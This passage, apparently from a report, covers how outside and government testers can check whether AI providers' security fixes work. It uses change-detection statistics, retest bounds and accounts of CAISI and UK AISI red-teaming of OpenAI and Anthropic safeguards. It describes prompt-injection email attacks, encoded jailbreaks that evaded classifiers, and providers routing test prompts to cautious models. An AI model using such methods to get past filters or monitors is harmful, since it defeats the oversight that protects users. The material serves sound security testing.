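Claude Code users had a similar problem in the spring of 2026. *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don’t Control* (Panin, 2026) reports that Anthropic traced complaints about quality to three changes that left the model itself untouched. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, added an instruction to be brief, and introduced a bug that discarded earlier reasoning after a session had been idle. Panin's piece is an opinion column against renting AI from big providers, and he describes all three changes as intentional, although one was a bug.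 Still, the episode shows that an assistant's behaviour can change enough to draw complaints while the model name stays the same.

Test results also depend on which product a researcher uses. In November 2026 DeepSeek gave developers access to features previously available only in its app, including a safety check that reviews a model's input and output, but developers have to switch the check on. A jailbreak that fails in DeepSeek's app might therefore work through the API with the same model.

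Safeguards and retirement dates can also differ between services hosting the same model. Microsoft's Azure applies its own content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's API does not have that filter. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon planned to keep serving it until 10 September, 143 days later. A flaw reported in that model in May would no longer have affected Anthropic's own API, but Amazon's customers would still have been using the model.

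To save resources, some hosts also run models with less precise numbers than the developer used in training. This is called quantization, and it can change the answers. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI disclosed the precision of each model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave the same test of difficult science questions to the open model GLM-4.6 through 15 providers. The model scored around 80% at two of them and below 40% at two others. The causes of such gaps include answers cut short and settings passed on incorrectly, so a model can perform very differently across hosts even when its weights are the same.

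### What a content hash can prove

Replicate, another of the seven hosts, offers the strongest link in the study between an evaluation and the system being served. It identifies each deployment by a *content hash*, a short string calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the file produces a different string. Replicate also keeps older versions available.

A researcher who records the hash when she runs a test can return to the same version later, or run the old and new versions side by side. This is very close to what she can do with ordinary software. Abraham and Bucknall take Replicate's system as proof that other providers could offer this kind of link and have chosen not to.

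A hash can identify a model and the software packaged with it, but a commercial assistant may have other parts that run on separate machines. The hash doesn't cover those parts. If the provider stops an attack with a filter outside the hosted package, the hash stays the same.

The researcher also has to trust Replicate to run the version it names, unless she has her own copy and some way to look inside Replicate's servers. Keeping old versions available can also endanger users if those versions are vulnerable. A provider shouldn't leave an email assistant that leaks data running on real inboxes so that auditors can compare it with the new version, but it could keep a copy that has access only to invented mail and let auditors attack that.

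### Three triggers, applied to a new filter

AI rules often require a provider to act after a "material change" or "substantial modification". Abraham and Bucknall argue that these phrases rarely come with a threshold that anyone could measure. They propose three triggers instead:

- **Capability:** the provider must evaluate the system again if its benchmark results shift beyond a set threshold, if its refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety tests, or if it gains a new dangerous ability.
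- **Drift:** the provider must update its documentation if answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move further than an agreed distance from earlier answers.
- **Component:** the provider must log and disclose, within a fixed period, any change to parts such as the system prompt, classifiers, routing, search or access to tools.

Suppose a researcher reports an email used to steal salary data, and two days later the provider installs a filter that blocks messages containing instructions to the assistant. The component trigger would apply immediately because the provider has changed a classifier. Outsiders would learn the date of the fix and which layer of the system was changed. OpenAI has never given those details for the first ShadowLeak fix.

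The other two triggers depend on which prompts the provider tests. Say the drift test has 10,000 prompts, and 50 of them ask about an email with hidden instructions. If the filter blocks all 50 and affects nothing else, 0.5% of the answers change, probably too few to require new documentation. Now say the safety test has 200 prompts, 20 of them with such emails that the assistant used to obey. Refusals rise by ten percentage points, and the provider may have to carry out a full evaluation. (These numbers are invented; the paper's thresholds are only illustrations too.)

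This gives providers an incentive to make narrow fixes. A filter that stops many variants of the attack will change more answers than one that recognises a single email, so the better fix is more likely to require an expensive evaluation. A provider in a hurry could avoid that work by blocking only the reported email. Regulators could reduce the problem by letting providers install urgent fixes before evaluating them, and by including variants of known attacks in the tests to expose narrow fixes.

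Retraining could also fail to meet any trigger. Abraham and Bucknall's examples of components are all parts around the model, but OpenAI changed the model's weights when it retrained its Atlas browser agent. If the retraining had barely affected the standard tests, it might not have met any trigger, even though it was a larger fix than a one-line filter rule. Adding the weights to the list of components would close this gap.

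The component trigger would do little for auditors if the changelog entries were vague. An entry such as "Updated email classifier, 4 March" is better than nothing, but it omits which weakness the provider was trying to fix and whether it tested the fix on a translated version of the email. Providers that adjust filters every day would also produce long lists that most customers would never read. Changelogs that software can search would help, but only two of the nine providers publish them.

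Accidental changes are a different problem, since a provider can't announce a change it doesn't know it has made. Panin reports that Anthropic admitted to a 2025 routing error that grew from affecting 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 traffic to affecting 16%. Only regular testing could catch an error like that, and outsiders could do some of this testing with statistical methods researchers have developed for detecting changes through an API.

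### Do the terms of service forbid checking?

Outsiders may need a provider's permission to do this testing. Abraham and Bucknall found terms at six of the nine providers that might restrict benchmarking. Cohere's terms explicitly forbid using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes", though Cohere scored highest for publishing transparency documents.

The other five providers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) have terms that restrict customers from using the service to build competing products. Abraham and Bucknall think this language could plausibly cover benchmarking, but that is a broad reading. A university researcher who checks whether an email attack still works isn't building a competitor, so the clause gives a provider a weak argument against her.

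Their real-world example is Anthropic's decision in mid-2025 to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause. Press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. But OpenAI is one of Anthropic's most direct competitors, so the case shows that Anthropic will enforce the clause against a rival and reveals very little about how it would treat an independent auditor.

One of the nine providers explicitly restricts benchmarking, and five others have terms that leave some doubt about whether it is allowed. Because of that doubt, a cautious university lawyer may advise against a test that the provider would not have objected to. Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for benchmarking done in good faith.

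### How much weight the scores can bear

Abraham and Bucknall measured what providers disclose, so a low score is not evidence of an insecure product. They also stress that missing disclosure doesn't prove misconduct. An assistant could leak email even if its provider published every snapshot and filter change, and a provider that published nothing could still repair its flaws well.

Many of the questions also required judgment, such as whether a provider re-evaluates its models systematically or has only done so a few times. The audit makes outright errors less likely, but no second person scored the providers independently. Meta's API was partly closed to the public during the study, so some of Meta's entries are unknown. The scores are most reliable where the evidence is simple, such as whether a system card names a snapshot.

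Some of the scores are also out of date. Most of the documents cited date from May 2026 or earlier. On 17 October DeepSeek announced it had moved its web and app chatbots to V4.1-Flash-1017, the same dated version it gave developers. This seems to earn DeepSeek the point for naming the snapshot behind a chatbot, which no provider earned in the study. Abraham and Bucknall do not appear to have published revised scores, and no provider seems to have answered them publicly.

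*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a larger and older survey with a broader scope, scored 13 companies on 100 points, from training data and energy use to bug bounties. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because the team changed the questions and made several of them harder (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

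The Index covers all of Abraham and Bucknall's nine providers except Cohere, but the two studies can rate the same company very differently. AI21 scored 66 in the Index and xAI scored 14, joint last. Yet xAI met the criteria for four of Abraham and Bucknall's seven questions about safety evaluations, while AI21 met them for two. xAI publishes safety results for its models but discloses little about how it builds them. An auditor who chose a provider by its Index score would rely largely on information unrelated to fixes.

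The Index does include some relevant questions, such as whether a company has a changelog, publishes its system prompt and reports major security incidents. It also covers whether a company publishes the prompts and code behind its safety tests. Publishing them could partly replace a chain of custody, because outsiders could run the same tests on the live service and see whether the results matched. Wan and colleagues found that companies often give too little detail for anyone to do this.

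Assistants that act on a user's behalf may have no published evaluation to match to the system being served. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey of 30 AI agents, 25 of which had no disclosed internal safety results. Developers often publish tests of the language model but very little about the agent they have built on it. The survey found documented prompt injection vulnerabilities for only two of the 30. Researchers have broken many agents with a single email or comment, so at least some of the other 28 probably had such vulnerabilities too.

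## Testing a fix from outside: methods and worked figures

When a reported attack stops working, an outside researcher still has to find out whether the assistant changed, whether the attack can still succeed, and whether the weakness behind it is gone. The answers can differ. For example, after OpenAI's August 2025 fix, ChatGPT had changed and the ShadowLeak email no longer worked, but Radware's variant, ZombieAgent, still extracted data.

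### Did the assistant change?

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou made an early attempt to measure changes of this kind by testing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models' performance shifted significantly between two releases several months apart, improving on some tasks and getting worse on others. That study is now mainly of historical interest. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that it took thousands of queries and compared versions that OpenAI had openly released as different. A later project, DailyBench, gave five models a standard test four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

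Researchers now usually compare batches of output from before and after a suspected change, and calculate how likely the difference would be if both came from the same system. With a closed model such as Claude, researchers have to collect the earlier batch themselves, so they need to start before they report the flaw.

Dima and colleagues had models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then measured simple features such as length and how positive the text sounded. They compared the distribution of each feature between two batches of texts using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard statistical method. With 11,000 texts per batch, comparing word counts alone detected a difference 97% of the time when one batch contained three percentage points more text from another model, but never when it contained two points more.

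The method also picked up an edit to a system prompt. The team asked Llama 3, an open model from Meta, for 3,000 book reviews, then added a line telling it to ignore the statement "You are the darkest and saddest LLM ever". The new reviews looked normal, but their average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.58 to 0.42. A similar line about being the "brightest and happiest" model also lowered the score, to 0.48. The test could detect a change, but nobody could have worked out the edit from the direction of the shift.

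Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, need far fewer replies because they compare the wording itself. They send the same prompts to both systems and count the positions at which two replies have the same token (a word or piece of a word). The distance between the batches is

distance = S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 · S(old, new)

where S is the average number of matches between two replies to the same prompt. If nothing has changed, old replies match new ones about as well as they match each other, and the distance is close to zero. To judge whether a larger distance could be chance, the researchers shuffle replies between the batches many times and see how often the shuffled distance is just as large.

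The test caught a real change 77.4% of the time in the median case, using 25 prompts with ten replies to each and holding false alarms to 5%. In the summer of 2024 the team applied it to 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models (an endpoint is one model as served by one company). Eleven gave output that differed from that of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, and the paper discloses that Liang cofounded that company.

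Other methods use more than the text. Before a model picks a token, it gives every possible token a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and repeat. The numbers wobble from one request to the next, so they average them for each token and compare the averages:

S = (1/m) · Σ |aᵢ(old) − aᵢ(new)|

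Here m is the number of different tokens seen, and aᵢ is the average log probability of token i. In tests on small open models, this method could detect a single step of further training. Checking every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

The team watched 189 endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes using a strict threshold, but it could not confirm most of them. When it asked about earlier suspected changes, two hosting companies said they could not share details, and xAI and another host did not reply.

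Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach returned log probabilities. A follow-up study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), describes a method that doesn't need them. The researchers look for *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely reply. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, so the model always takes the top token. When two tokens are tied, its reply varies between them. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time.

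Each check sends five such prompts three times each. When nothing has changed, a tied pair still gives the same token all three times in one case out of four, but all five prompts would do so together only about once in 1,000 checks. The team monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, counted only shifts that lasted at least four days, and found eight. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected a Mistral model's name to a different model.

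| Method | What the tester needs | Amount or cost | Use on a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text features | Replies only | 3,000 to 22,000 texts per batch in the experiments | Possible in principle, impractical by hand |
| Model equality testing | Replies, with the same settings each time | About 250 replies per batch; under $1 through an API | Possible but tedious |
| Log probability tracking | An API that returns log probabilities | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | No |
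| Border inputs | Control of temperature and a visible first token | About $2.20 a year for hourly checks | No |

The entries for chatbots are inferences, because all four teams worked through APIs or on their own machines. A patient researcher could collect 250 replies in a chat app, but if the app's hidden instructions include the date or facts about her, the replies may differ even though the provider has changed nothing. She also can't rely on the chatbot to say which model it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models could usually name their family and developer but gave unreliable answers about their size. Telling a model in its system prompt that it was Llama often made it say so.

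### How a change detector can miss a security fix

All these methods use harmless prompts, so they can miss a fix that affects only attacks. If a provider adds a filter that blocks emails containing hidden instructions, a test prompt such as the letter "x" will not trigger it. The model's probabilities stay the same, and the detector finds nothing. New graphics chips in the provider's data centre can also trigger the detector, even if the attack still works. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish changes to the model from changes to the machines running it.

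As a rough illustration, the researchers' own monitoring recorded no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints in the second half of 2025, although OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in August. The fix was in ChatGPT's Deep Research mode and the endpoints were for developers, so this doesn't count against the method. But an auditor who relied on the detector would have had no reason to think OpenAI had fixed anything.

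Retraining is easier to notice. Gao and colleagues trained a small Llama model further on code, and their test detected the change more than half the time from how the model continued Wikipedia articles. A provider that retrains a model to resist malicious emails will probably also shift its answers on other subjects. If an attack stops working but a sensitive test detects no change in the model, a filter or a restriction on tools becomes somewhat more likely than retraining. The researcher would have to be sure that she was attacking and testing the same model, which is hard to establish for a chatbot.

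### Does the reported attack still work?

The researcher has to repeat the attack to find out whether it can still succeed. Suppose the invented email that steals salary data worked in half of her attempts before she reported it. A week later she tries it ten times, and no data leaks. If the attack still worked half the time, there would be only a 1 in 1,024 chance of ten failures in a row, so she can be confident that something has changed, at least for her account.

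She can be much less confident that the attack has become rare. If an attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the one-sided 95% bound. If the true success rate were any higher, she would see a clean run of that length less than 5% of the time.

| Clean tries | Success rate not ruled out | Leaks from 1,000 emails at that rate |
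|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 26% | about 260 |
| 59 | just under 5% | about 50 |
| 299 | just under 1% | about 10 |

The attack's earlier success rate matters as much as the number of failed attempts. If the email had worked only one time in ten, ten failures in a row would happen 35% of the time even without a fix. When Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers could not reproduce an intermittent logging gap, the reply meant little without the number of attempts.

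A fix may also make an attack less likely without stopping it. Suppose the email leaked data in 10 of 20 tries before the fix and 6 of 20 after. A standard two-sided test gives p ≈ 0.20, meaning that if nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. With the same rates but 60 tries each (30 leaks before and 18 after), p falls to about 0.025, which is much stronger evidence of a change. An exact test, which is stricter with small samples, gives p-values of about 0.33 and 0.04.

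Small tests miss real improvements too. If the fix cut the success rate from 50% to 30%, a comparison with 20 tries on each side would detect the drop only about a quarter of the time, and one with 60 on each side would detect it about 60% of the time.

These figures are valid only if the tries are independent and the researcher chose their number in advance. If she keeps adding tries until the difference looks convincing, she will eventually mistake chance for a real difference. She should also decide beforehand what counts as a success. For this email, she should count each request that carries salary data to her test server, because the assistant's visible summary may look harmless even when data has leaked.

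If a researcher testing through an API sets the temperature to zero to get repeatable answers, sixty nearly identical runs will give her little more information than one. Abraham and Bucknall also warn that a temperature of zero or a fixed random seed only reduces variation within one snapshot of the model. The provider could still replace that snapshot between Monday's test and Friday's.

### Rollout, flagged accounts, memory and routing

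The calculation can also fail because the researcher and other users may be using different versions of the assistant. Providers often release a change to some users first, as OpenAI did when it sent a fix for one of Tenable's findings to 1% of users. Suppose half of all accounts have the fix. A researcher with one account has a 1 in 2 chance of testing only the fixed version, and repeating the test on that account doesn't help. She could send 299 emails and get only clean results while the attack still worked on the other half of accounts. With five independent accounts, the chance that all five have the fix is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32.

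If a share u of accounts is still unfixed, the probability that five independent test accounts all have the fix is (1 − u)⁵. So if all five are clean, up to 45% of accounts could still lack the fix, at the same 95% level. To bring that limit below 10%, the researcher would need 29 clean accounts. These figures hold only if the accounts are independent, and accounts opened on the same afternoon, on the same plan and from the same address may all fall into the same rollout group.

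A researcher can also wrongly conclude that a fix has failed. If the attack still works on her account, the fix may be sound but not have reached her yet. She can report that the leak occurred that day, but should test again before calling the fix a failure.

The provider's systems may also have flagged her account after weeks of malicious emails, and may now block her requests or send them to a more cautious model. The attack would then fail for her but still work against other users. To check for this, a colleague whose account has never been used to test attacks can run the same test. They can also both try a harmless trick unrelated to the reported flaw. If it works on the colleague's account and fails on hers, her results are better evidence of how the provider treats her account than of whether the fix works.

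Memory causes a similar problem. The assistant may have saved a note from an earlier session that this user tests security, which could make it more cautious. Or it may have saved one of the attacker's instructions, which could make the attack work when it would fail on a clean account. She should switch memory off, check that nothing is stored, and start each try in a new conversation. If the attack uses memory, as ZombieAgent did, she should test that separately with memory on.

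Routing can send requests from a single account to two different systems. Suppose four requests in five go to a repaired model and the rest go to an old one, on which the email still works half the time. The overall success rate is 10%, and the email will fail in all of ten tries 35% of the time. Statistical detectors can also miss this kind of mixing. Cai and colleagues mixed replies from large Llama models with replies from compressed copies of them. When the copies supplied a fifth of the replies, model equality testing flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, which is no better than its false alarm rate.

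Routing that depends on content is worse for a tester than random routing, which gives every request some chance of reaching the weaker model. A classifier might send a tester's well-known test email to a cautious model every time, but send a real attacker's subtler email to the ordinary one. Cai and colleagues describe the possibility that a dishonest provider could do this deliberately, by recognising standard test prompts and answering them with the proper model. An honest provider's safety routing could have the same effect by accident.

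An outsider can't rule all of this out, but she can reduce the problems by spreading her tries over several accounts and days, and by recording the time, the app and any model name shown for each try. She should also report results by account, because a total of sixty failures could be spread evenly over five accounts or come entirely from one that leaked every time.

### Is the weakness gone?

The researcher needs to test variants of the reported email as well as the original, because a filter that recognises only the original would pass every repeat test even if the weakness remained. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for running language models more safely, recommends testing every update on a fixed set of requests, so that results are comparable over time, and on a fresh set that differs from it. For a security fix, the original email belongs in the fixed set and new variants belong in the fresh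 one.

The variants should differ in how they work as well as in their wording. After OpenAI's August fix, a researcher could have rewritten the ShadowLeak email in 50 ways and seen every version fail without discovering the method ZombieAgent used. For the salary email, she might change the language, hide the instructions in an attachment or a calendar invitation, or send the data out through a clickable link instead of an image.

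She should also keep some variants from the provider until the fix is in place, because the provider could block each variant it sees without repairing the weakness. Leaving them out of her report may not be enough, since every email she tries on the live service passes through the provider's computers and may end up in its logs. If she wants a variant to be new to the provider, she can't send it before the fix, so she will have no earlier success rate to compare with.

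A researcher can test some variants of an attack before reporting the flaw and save others until after the fix. If a variant that used to work now fails, that is evidence that the fix covers it. If a saved variant fails, it may never have worked. But if a saved variant leaks data, the weakness is still there, and she can show this without an earlier figure for comparison.

She also has to send ordinary requests, because an assistant that refuses to read any email will pass every attack test. A good set includes honest messages that resemble attacks, such as one that asks the reader to forward an invoice to accounts. *RADE* suggests a simple measure for this comparison, the share of requests for which the outcome changes from one version to the next:

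D = P(outcome before ≠ outcome after)

Outcomes here are categories such as "answered", "refused" or "passed to a human". The measure would quickly reveal a filter that had begun to reject legitimate mail, but *RADE* points out that it ignores what an answer contains. If the assistant summarised the inbox both before and after an update, but after the update also sent the salary data to a stranger, D would be zero, so the researcher still has to check her server.

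*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies building products on a hosted model run such tests automatically and refuse any update that fails. The tests would catch a fix that broke honest uses, and some fixes that didn't work. The proposal helps only if the company can stay on the old version, but a provider can change its filters or servers without giving customers that choice.

Suppose the researcher runs 60 tries of each test, 12 on each of five accounts, with these invented results:

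| Test | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original email leaks data | 30 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Reworded email leaks data | 27 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| French translation leaks data | Not sent | 18 of 60 |
| Email with ready-made addresses leaks data | Not sent | 0 of 60 |
| Assistant handles ordinary email properly | 58 of 60 | 57 of 60 |

The fix evidently works against the original email and one rewording. The French version still succeeds, so the weakness remains. The clean result for ready-made addresses is weak evidence, because that email might have failed before the fix too. Ordinary requests work about as well as before, but a test of 60 requests could easily miss a fix that wrongly blocks one honest email in a hundred.

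If the French version had also failed 60 times, she still could not say that the weakness was gone, because the 95% bound applies only to more tries of the same kind. An attacker will keep looking until an email works, rather than pick one at random from her list. Sixty failures of one translation are also weak evidence about other translations. She would learn more about French attacks in general by sending 60 different French emails once each, though less about any one of them.

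Testing many variants also produces false alarms by chance. If she compares 20 variants before and after a fix that did nothing, and treats p below 0.05 as a real difference, she has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Dima and colleagues correct for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0025. A confirmed leak needs no such correction, because she can observe directly whether data reached her server.

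### Why clean tests don't reveal the layer

The results don't show which part of the assistant the provider changed. An English-only filter would produce this pattern. So would a new line in the system prompt that the model follows less reliably in French, or retraining on mostly English examples.

A thousand tests without a leak would give the researcher a tighter bound on the attack's success rate, but they would not identify the layer that was changed, because a filter, retraining or a restricted tool could each produce that result. She would learn more from a leak. One in French, for example, would at least rule out a block on every outside address. To identify the layer, she needs the provider's change records or access to the parts themselves.

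### How to word the finding

Even a researcher who has done all this well can draw too strong a conclusion, such as "the provider has fixed the flaw" or "the provider has only added a filter". *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers of AI models, avoids this mistake. It used model equality testing to catch resellers whose output differed from the official model's, but warned that passing the test does not certify a reseller as honest, because the test covers only the samples used.

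A finding on the invented results could read:

From 3 to 5 March, the reported email leaked no data in 60 attempts, 12 on each of five accounts. In February it had leaked data in 30 of 60 attempts on the same accounts. If the attempts were independent and all five accounts had the same system, this email's success rate on that system was below 5% (one-sided 95% bound). If the five accounts were typical of all accounts, up to 45% of accounts could still have lacked the change. A French translation leaked data in 18 of 60 attempts, so the weakness could still be exploited on those dates. The assistant handled 57 of 60 ordinary email requests properly, compared with 58 of 60 in February. The tests covered only the web app with memory switched off, and did not include attachments or calendar invitations. They do not show which part of the assistant changed, when, or whether the provider changed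 it in response to the report.

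## Government testers with inside access at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of how government researchers had attacked their assistants with the companies' help. The researchers worked for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They could see much of what outside researchers have to guess, such as which filter had stopped an attack, and they could often attack an improved version afterwards. But the public knows the results mostly from the companies, and no published source confirms that anyone retested the fastest of the fixes.

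### Two flaws that OpenAI fixed in a day

CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a mode in which ChatGPT carries out tasks with a remote browser and other tools. Before the flaws were fixed, a sophisticated attacker could in some circumstances have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using during a session, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The attacker could then have impersonated the user on other websites where they were logged in.

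Both were ordinary software flaws, and at first CAISI thought OpenAI's protections made them useless to an attacker. CAISI then got past those protections by combining the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent's model. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

That same summer, OpenAI took about seven weeks to fix ShadowLeak. Radware had reported ShadowLeak through a bounty platform, while CAISI was working with OpenAI directly, but the type of flaw may matter more. Engineers can sometimes fix an ordinary software bug in hours, and fixing one bug can stop an attack that depends on several. OpenAI's engineers are unlikely to have retrained a model in a day, but they might have changed a filter. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company can rapidly update the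 agent's filters when it learns of a new attack.

Neither kind of fix would have made the model itself harder to hijack. OpenAI had tested the model without its surrounding protections, using attacks that told it to fetch private data through the visual browser. The model resisted 67% of these attacks, while one of OpenAI's earlier agents resisted 75%. If OpenAI repaired only the two software flaws, an attacker who found another flaw could have tried the same kind of hijacking again.

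Retesting the original attack would have taken little effort, because if an attack used to work half the time, ten failures in a row are strong evidence of a change. CAISI may well have done this, but neither OpenAI nor CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, which relies on the companies' posts, mentions it. OpenAI also doesn't say which part it changed or how long the flaws had existed. CAISI was testing the released product, so real users were probably exposed for a time, and OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement whether anyone had attacked them.

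### What the testers could see

For CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI mentions only early access, which helped CAISI understand how the system was built. UK AISI received much more access for its work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and Anthropic describes similar access for government testers. The last column of the table is an inference from what the companies say they provided.

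| What testers received | From | What it can reveal about a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes of safeguards | Both | Whether a fix works before users depend on it |
| Helpful-only models, which have refusals or other safeguards removed | Both | Whether a filter works when the model doesn't refuse first |
| Internal policies on what to block | Both | Whether an answer that gets through is a failure or something the company allows |
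| The written reasoning of monitor models | OpenAI | Why a filter blocked an attack, and whether a variant might pass |
| Classifier scores | Anthropic | How close a blocked attack came to passing |
| Configurations with some protections switched off | Both | Which layer stopped the attack |
| Testing with account bans switched off | OpenAI | Whether an attack still works when the tester's account isn't the obstacle |

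CyberScoop adds training data to the list. Neither company mentions it, so this is probably a mistake.

Seeing the monitor's reasoning helps testers because OpenAI's biology filter has two stages. A fast classifier decides whether a message concerns biology, and if it does, a slower reasoning model judges whether the content is dangerous. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught 96% of biology content, and the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous content in a set of difficult examples. If a harmful answer gets through, an outsider can't tell which stage missed it, but a tester who can see the reasoning can check whether the message reached the reasoning model. If it didn't, retraining the reasoning model won't fix the problem.

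Scores help with attacks that fail. Suppose a filter blocks everything that scores above 0.5, and a fix raises a jailbreak's score from 0.3 to 0.52. From outside, the fix looks complete. A tester with the scores would see that a slight rewording might get through again, which is much less likely if the new score is 0.99. (These numbers are invented.)

Access to a company's policies can also show testers whether an answer is a failed fix or permitted material. Before ChatGPT Agent's release, 16 specialists with biosafety-relevant doctorates submitted conversations they thought were unsafe or needed review, and 16 of the submissions exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. OpenAI either blocked the content or decided on review that its policy allowed it. An outsider who later got one of those answers could not know whether the block had failed or OpenAI had allowed the content.

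A helpful-only model gives testers a baseline for judging harm. OpenAI reported that the testing company FAR.AI found a possible way past all of GPT-5's monitoring, but that the method made the answers substantially worse. A tester can measure how much worse by asking a helpful-only version the same questions and comparing the answers. A fix that leaves an attack working but makes its answers useless may be good enough.

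The best published example of switching protections off comes from OpenAI's own tests in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a universal jailbreak that the company's automated attacker found and then tried on a benchmark of hacking tasks:

| Test | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, with the original safeguards | 10.0% |
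| Jailbreak, with strengthened safeguards | 0% |

The model solved almost as many tasks with the jailbreak as without it, so the jailbreak had not made the model worse at hacking. The safeguards therefore caused the fall to 10%, and the new ones caused the fall to zero. An outsider couldn't have separated these effects, because outsiders can't switch off blocking. The result covers only that jailbreak, but it is more specific than anything OpenAI published about the fixes for the flaws CAISI found.

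Account bans could stop an outsider from testing at all. During the work on ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI sent two days of its testers' traffic through its normal enforcement process. Every tester active in those two days ended up in a queue for human review, and OpenAI's staff banned their accounts. A researcher without an exemption might lose her account before OpenAI had fixed anything for her to retest.

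### Probe, fix and retest at OpenAI

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, looking for universal jailbreaks. It attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and UK AISI attacked again. OpenAI says that the teams met about once a week and that it built special test configurations in response to UK AISI's results. The work continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

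UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies, or training its classifiers further. Some weaknesses were in the product's configuration, which let harmful content enter or leave without triggering moderation. UK AISI found these by testing the whole product. A test of the classifier alone could have given excellent results and still missed them, because the content bypassed the classifier.

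The system cards show how far some of these fixes had progressed when each product launched. By 17 July, UK AISI had completed four rounds of testing and found seven universal attacks. It began with an older model, o3, and earlier safeguards, but the attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI said it had patched all seven and would share the updated system with the testers. So when ChatGPT Agent launched, the testers had yet to check at least some of OpenAI's fixes.

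GPT-5 launched the next month with a known vulnerability. UK AISI had several jailbreaks that overcame the model's refusals but not OpenAI's monitor, and one that evaded every layer. OpenAI wrote that this last one "is being patched" and argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off numerous warnings and eventually lost their account. This is an obstacle for someone who has to invent the attack, but much less of one for someone who gets a finished jailbreak from another person.

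In September, OpenAI reported that UK AISI thought the full set of safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of the intensive testing, universal attacks required sophisticated techniques, and developing them triggered many warnings. This is good evidence that UK AISI tested improved versions and that attacks had become harder, though some universal attacks were still possible. OpenAI didn't publish a list matching each report to its fix and retest, so outsiders can't tell how well the original seven attacks, or variants of them, worked against the final system.

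### Patches and a redesign at Anthropic

CAISI and UK AISI also attacked several versions of the classifiers that guard Anthropic's Claude models, before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the teams were in daily contact during the most important phases.

Anthropic fixed some weaknesses individually. For example, it patched early classifiers that could miss an attack if the text contained certain false annotations. Testers also disguised harmful requests with ciphers and substituted characters. Anthropic says it improved its detection to block such content "regardless of encoding method", but it gives no test results to support such a broad claim, and someone can always invent another encoding.

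One universal jailbreak encoded harmful conversations in a way that the usual detection methods missed. Anthropic decided that the jailbreak had exposed a class of weaknesses, so it restructured its safeguards instead of teaching its classifiers to recognise that encoding.

Testers have more to check after a redesign than after a patch. With a patch, they can concentrate on the reported attack, its variants and ordinary requests, while making sure that older fixes still hold. A redesign makes earlier test results out of date, and attacks that Anthropic stopped months ago might work again, so testers would need to repeat them all. The extra work may be worthwhile, because patching encodings one at a time could go on indefinitely.

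Anthropic did not describe the new architecture in September. It may have been the combined classifier that Cunningham and colleagues described in a paper the following January, since that was also a response to disguised attacks. If so, the paper's vulnerability counts before and after the change are the closest thing to a public retest, but they don't show whether the government testers' original jailbreak fails.

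Government testers also built an automated system that turned a less effective jailbreak into a universal one. Anthropic said in its account that it was still using the result to improve its safeguards. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems". The technique may have grown out of the same work.

### What CAISI and UK AISI published

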